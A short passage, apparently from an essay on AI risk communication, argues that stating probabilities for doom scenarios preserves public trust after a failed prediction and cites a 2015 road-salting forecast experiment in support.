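Stating a probability should make people less likely to use a failed scenario to dismiss better-supported warnings. But *Consider chilling out in 2028* doubts that most people would understand the probability. It suggests they would treat a 10% chance of doom as either impossible or certain, and would still dismiss those warnings if the scenario failed.

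A 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn is more encouraging. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Adding the probability of freezing improved their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice, while making false alarms slightly rarer didn't significantly improve either. Participants could practise over many nights and soon saw the results, which nobody will be able to do with superintelligence. Still, the experiment suggests that a forecaster who wants to keep people's trust should worry less about avoiding every false alarm and more about saying how likely each warning is to be false.
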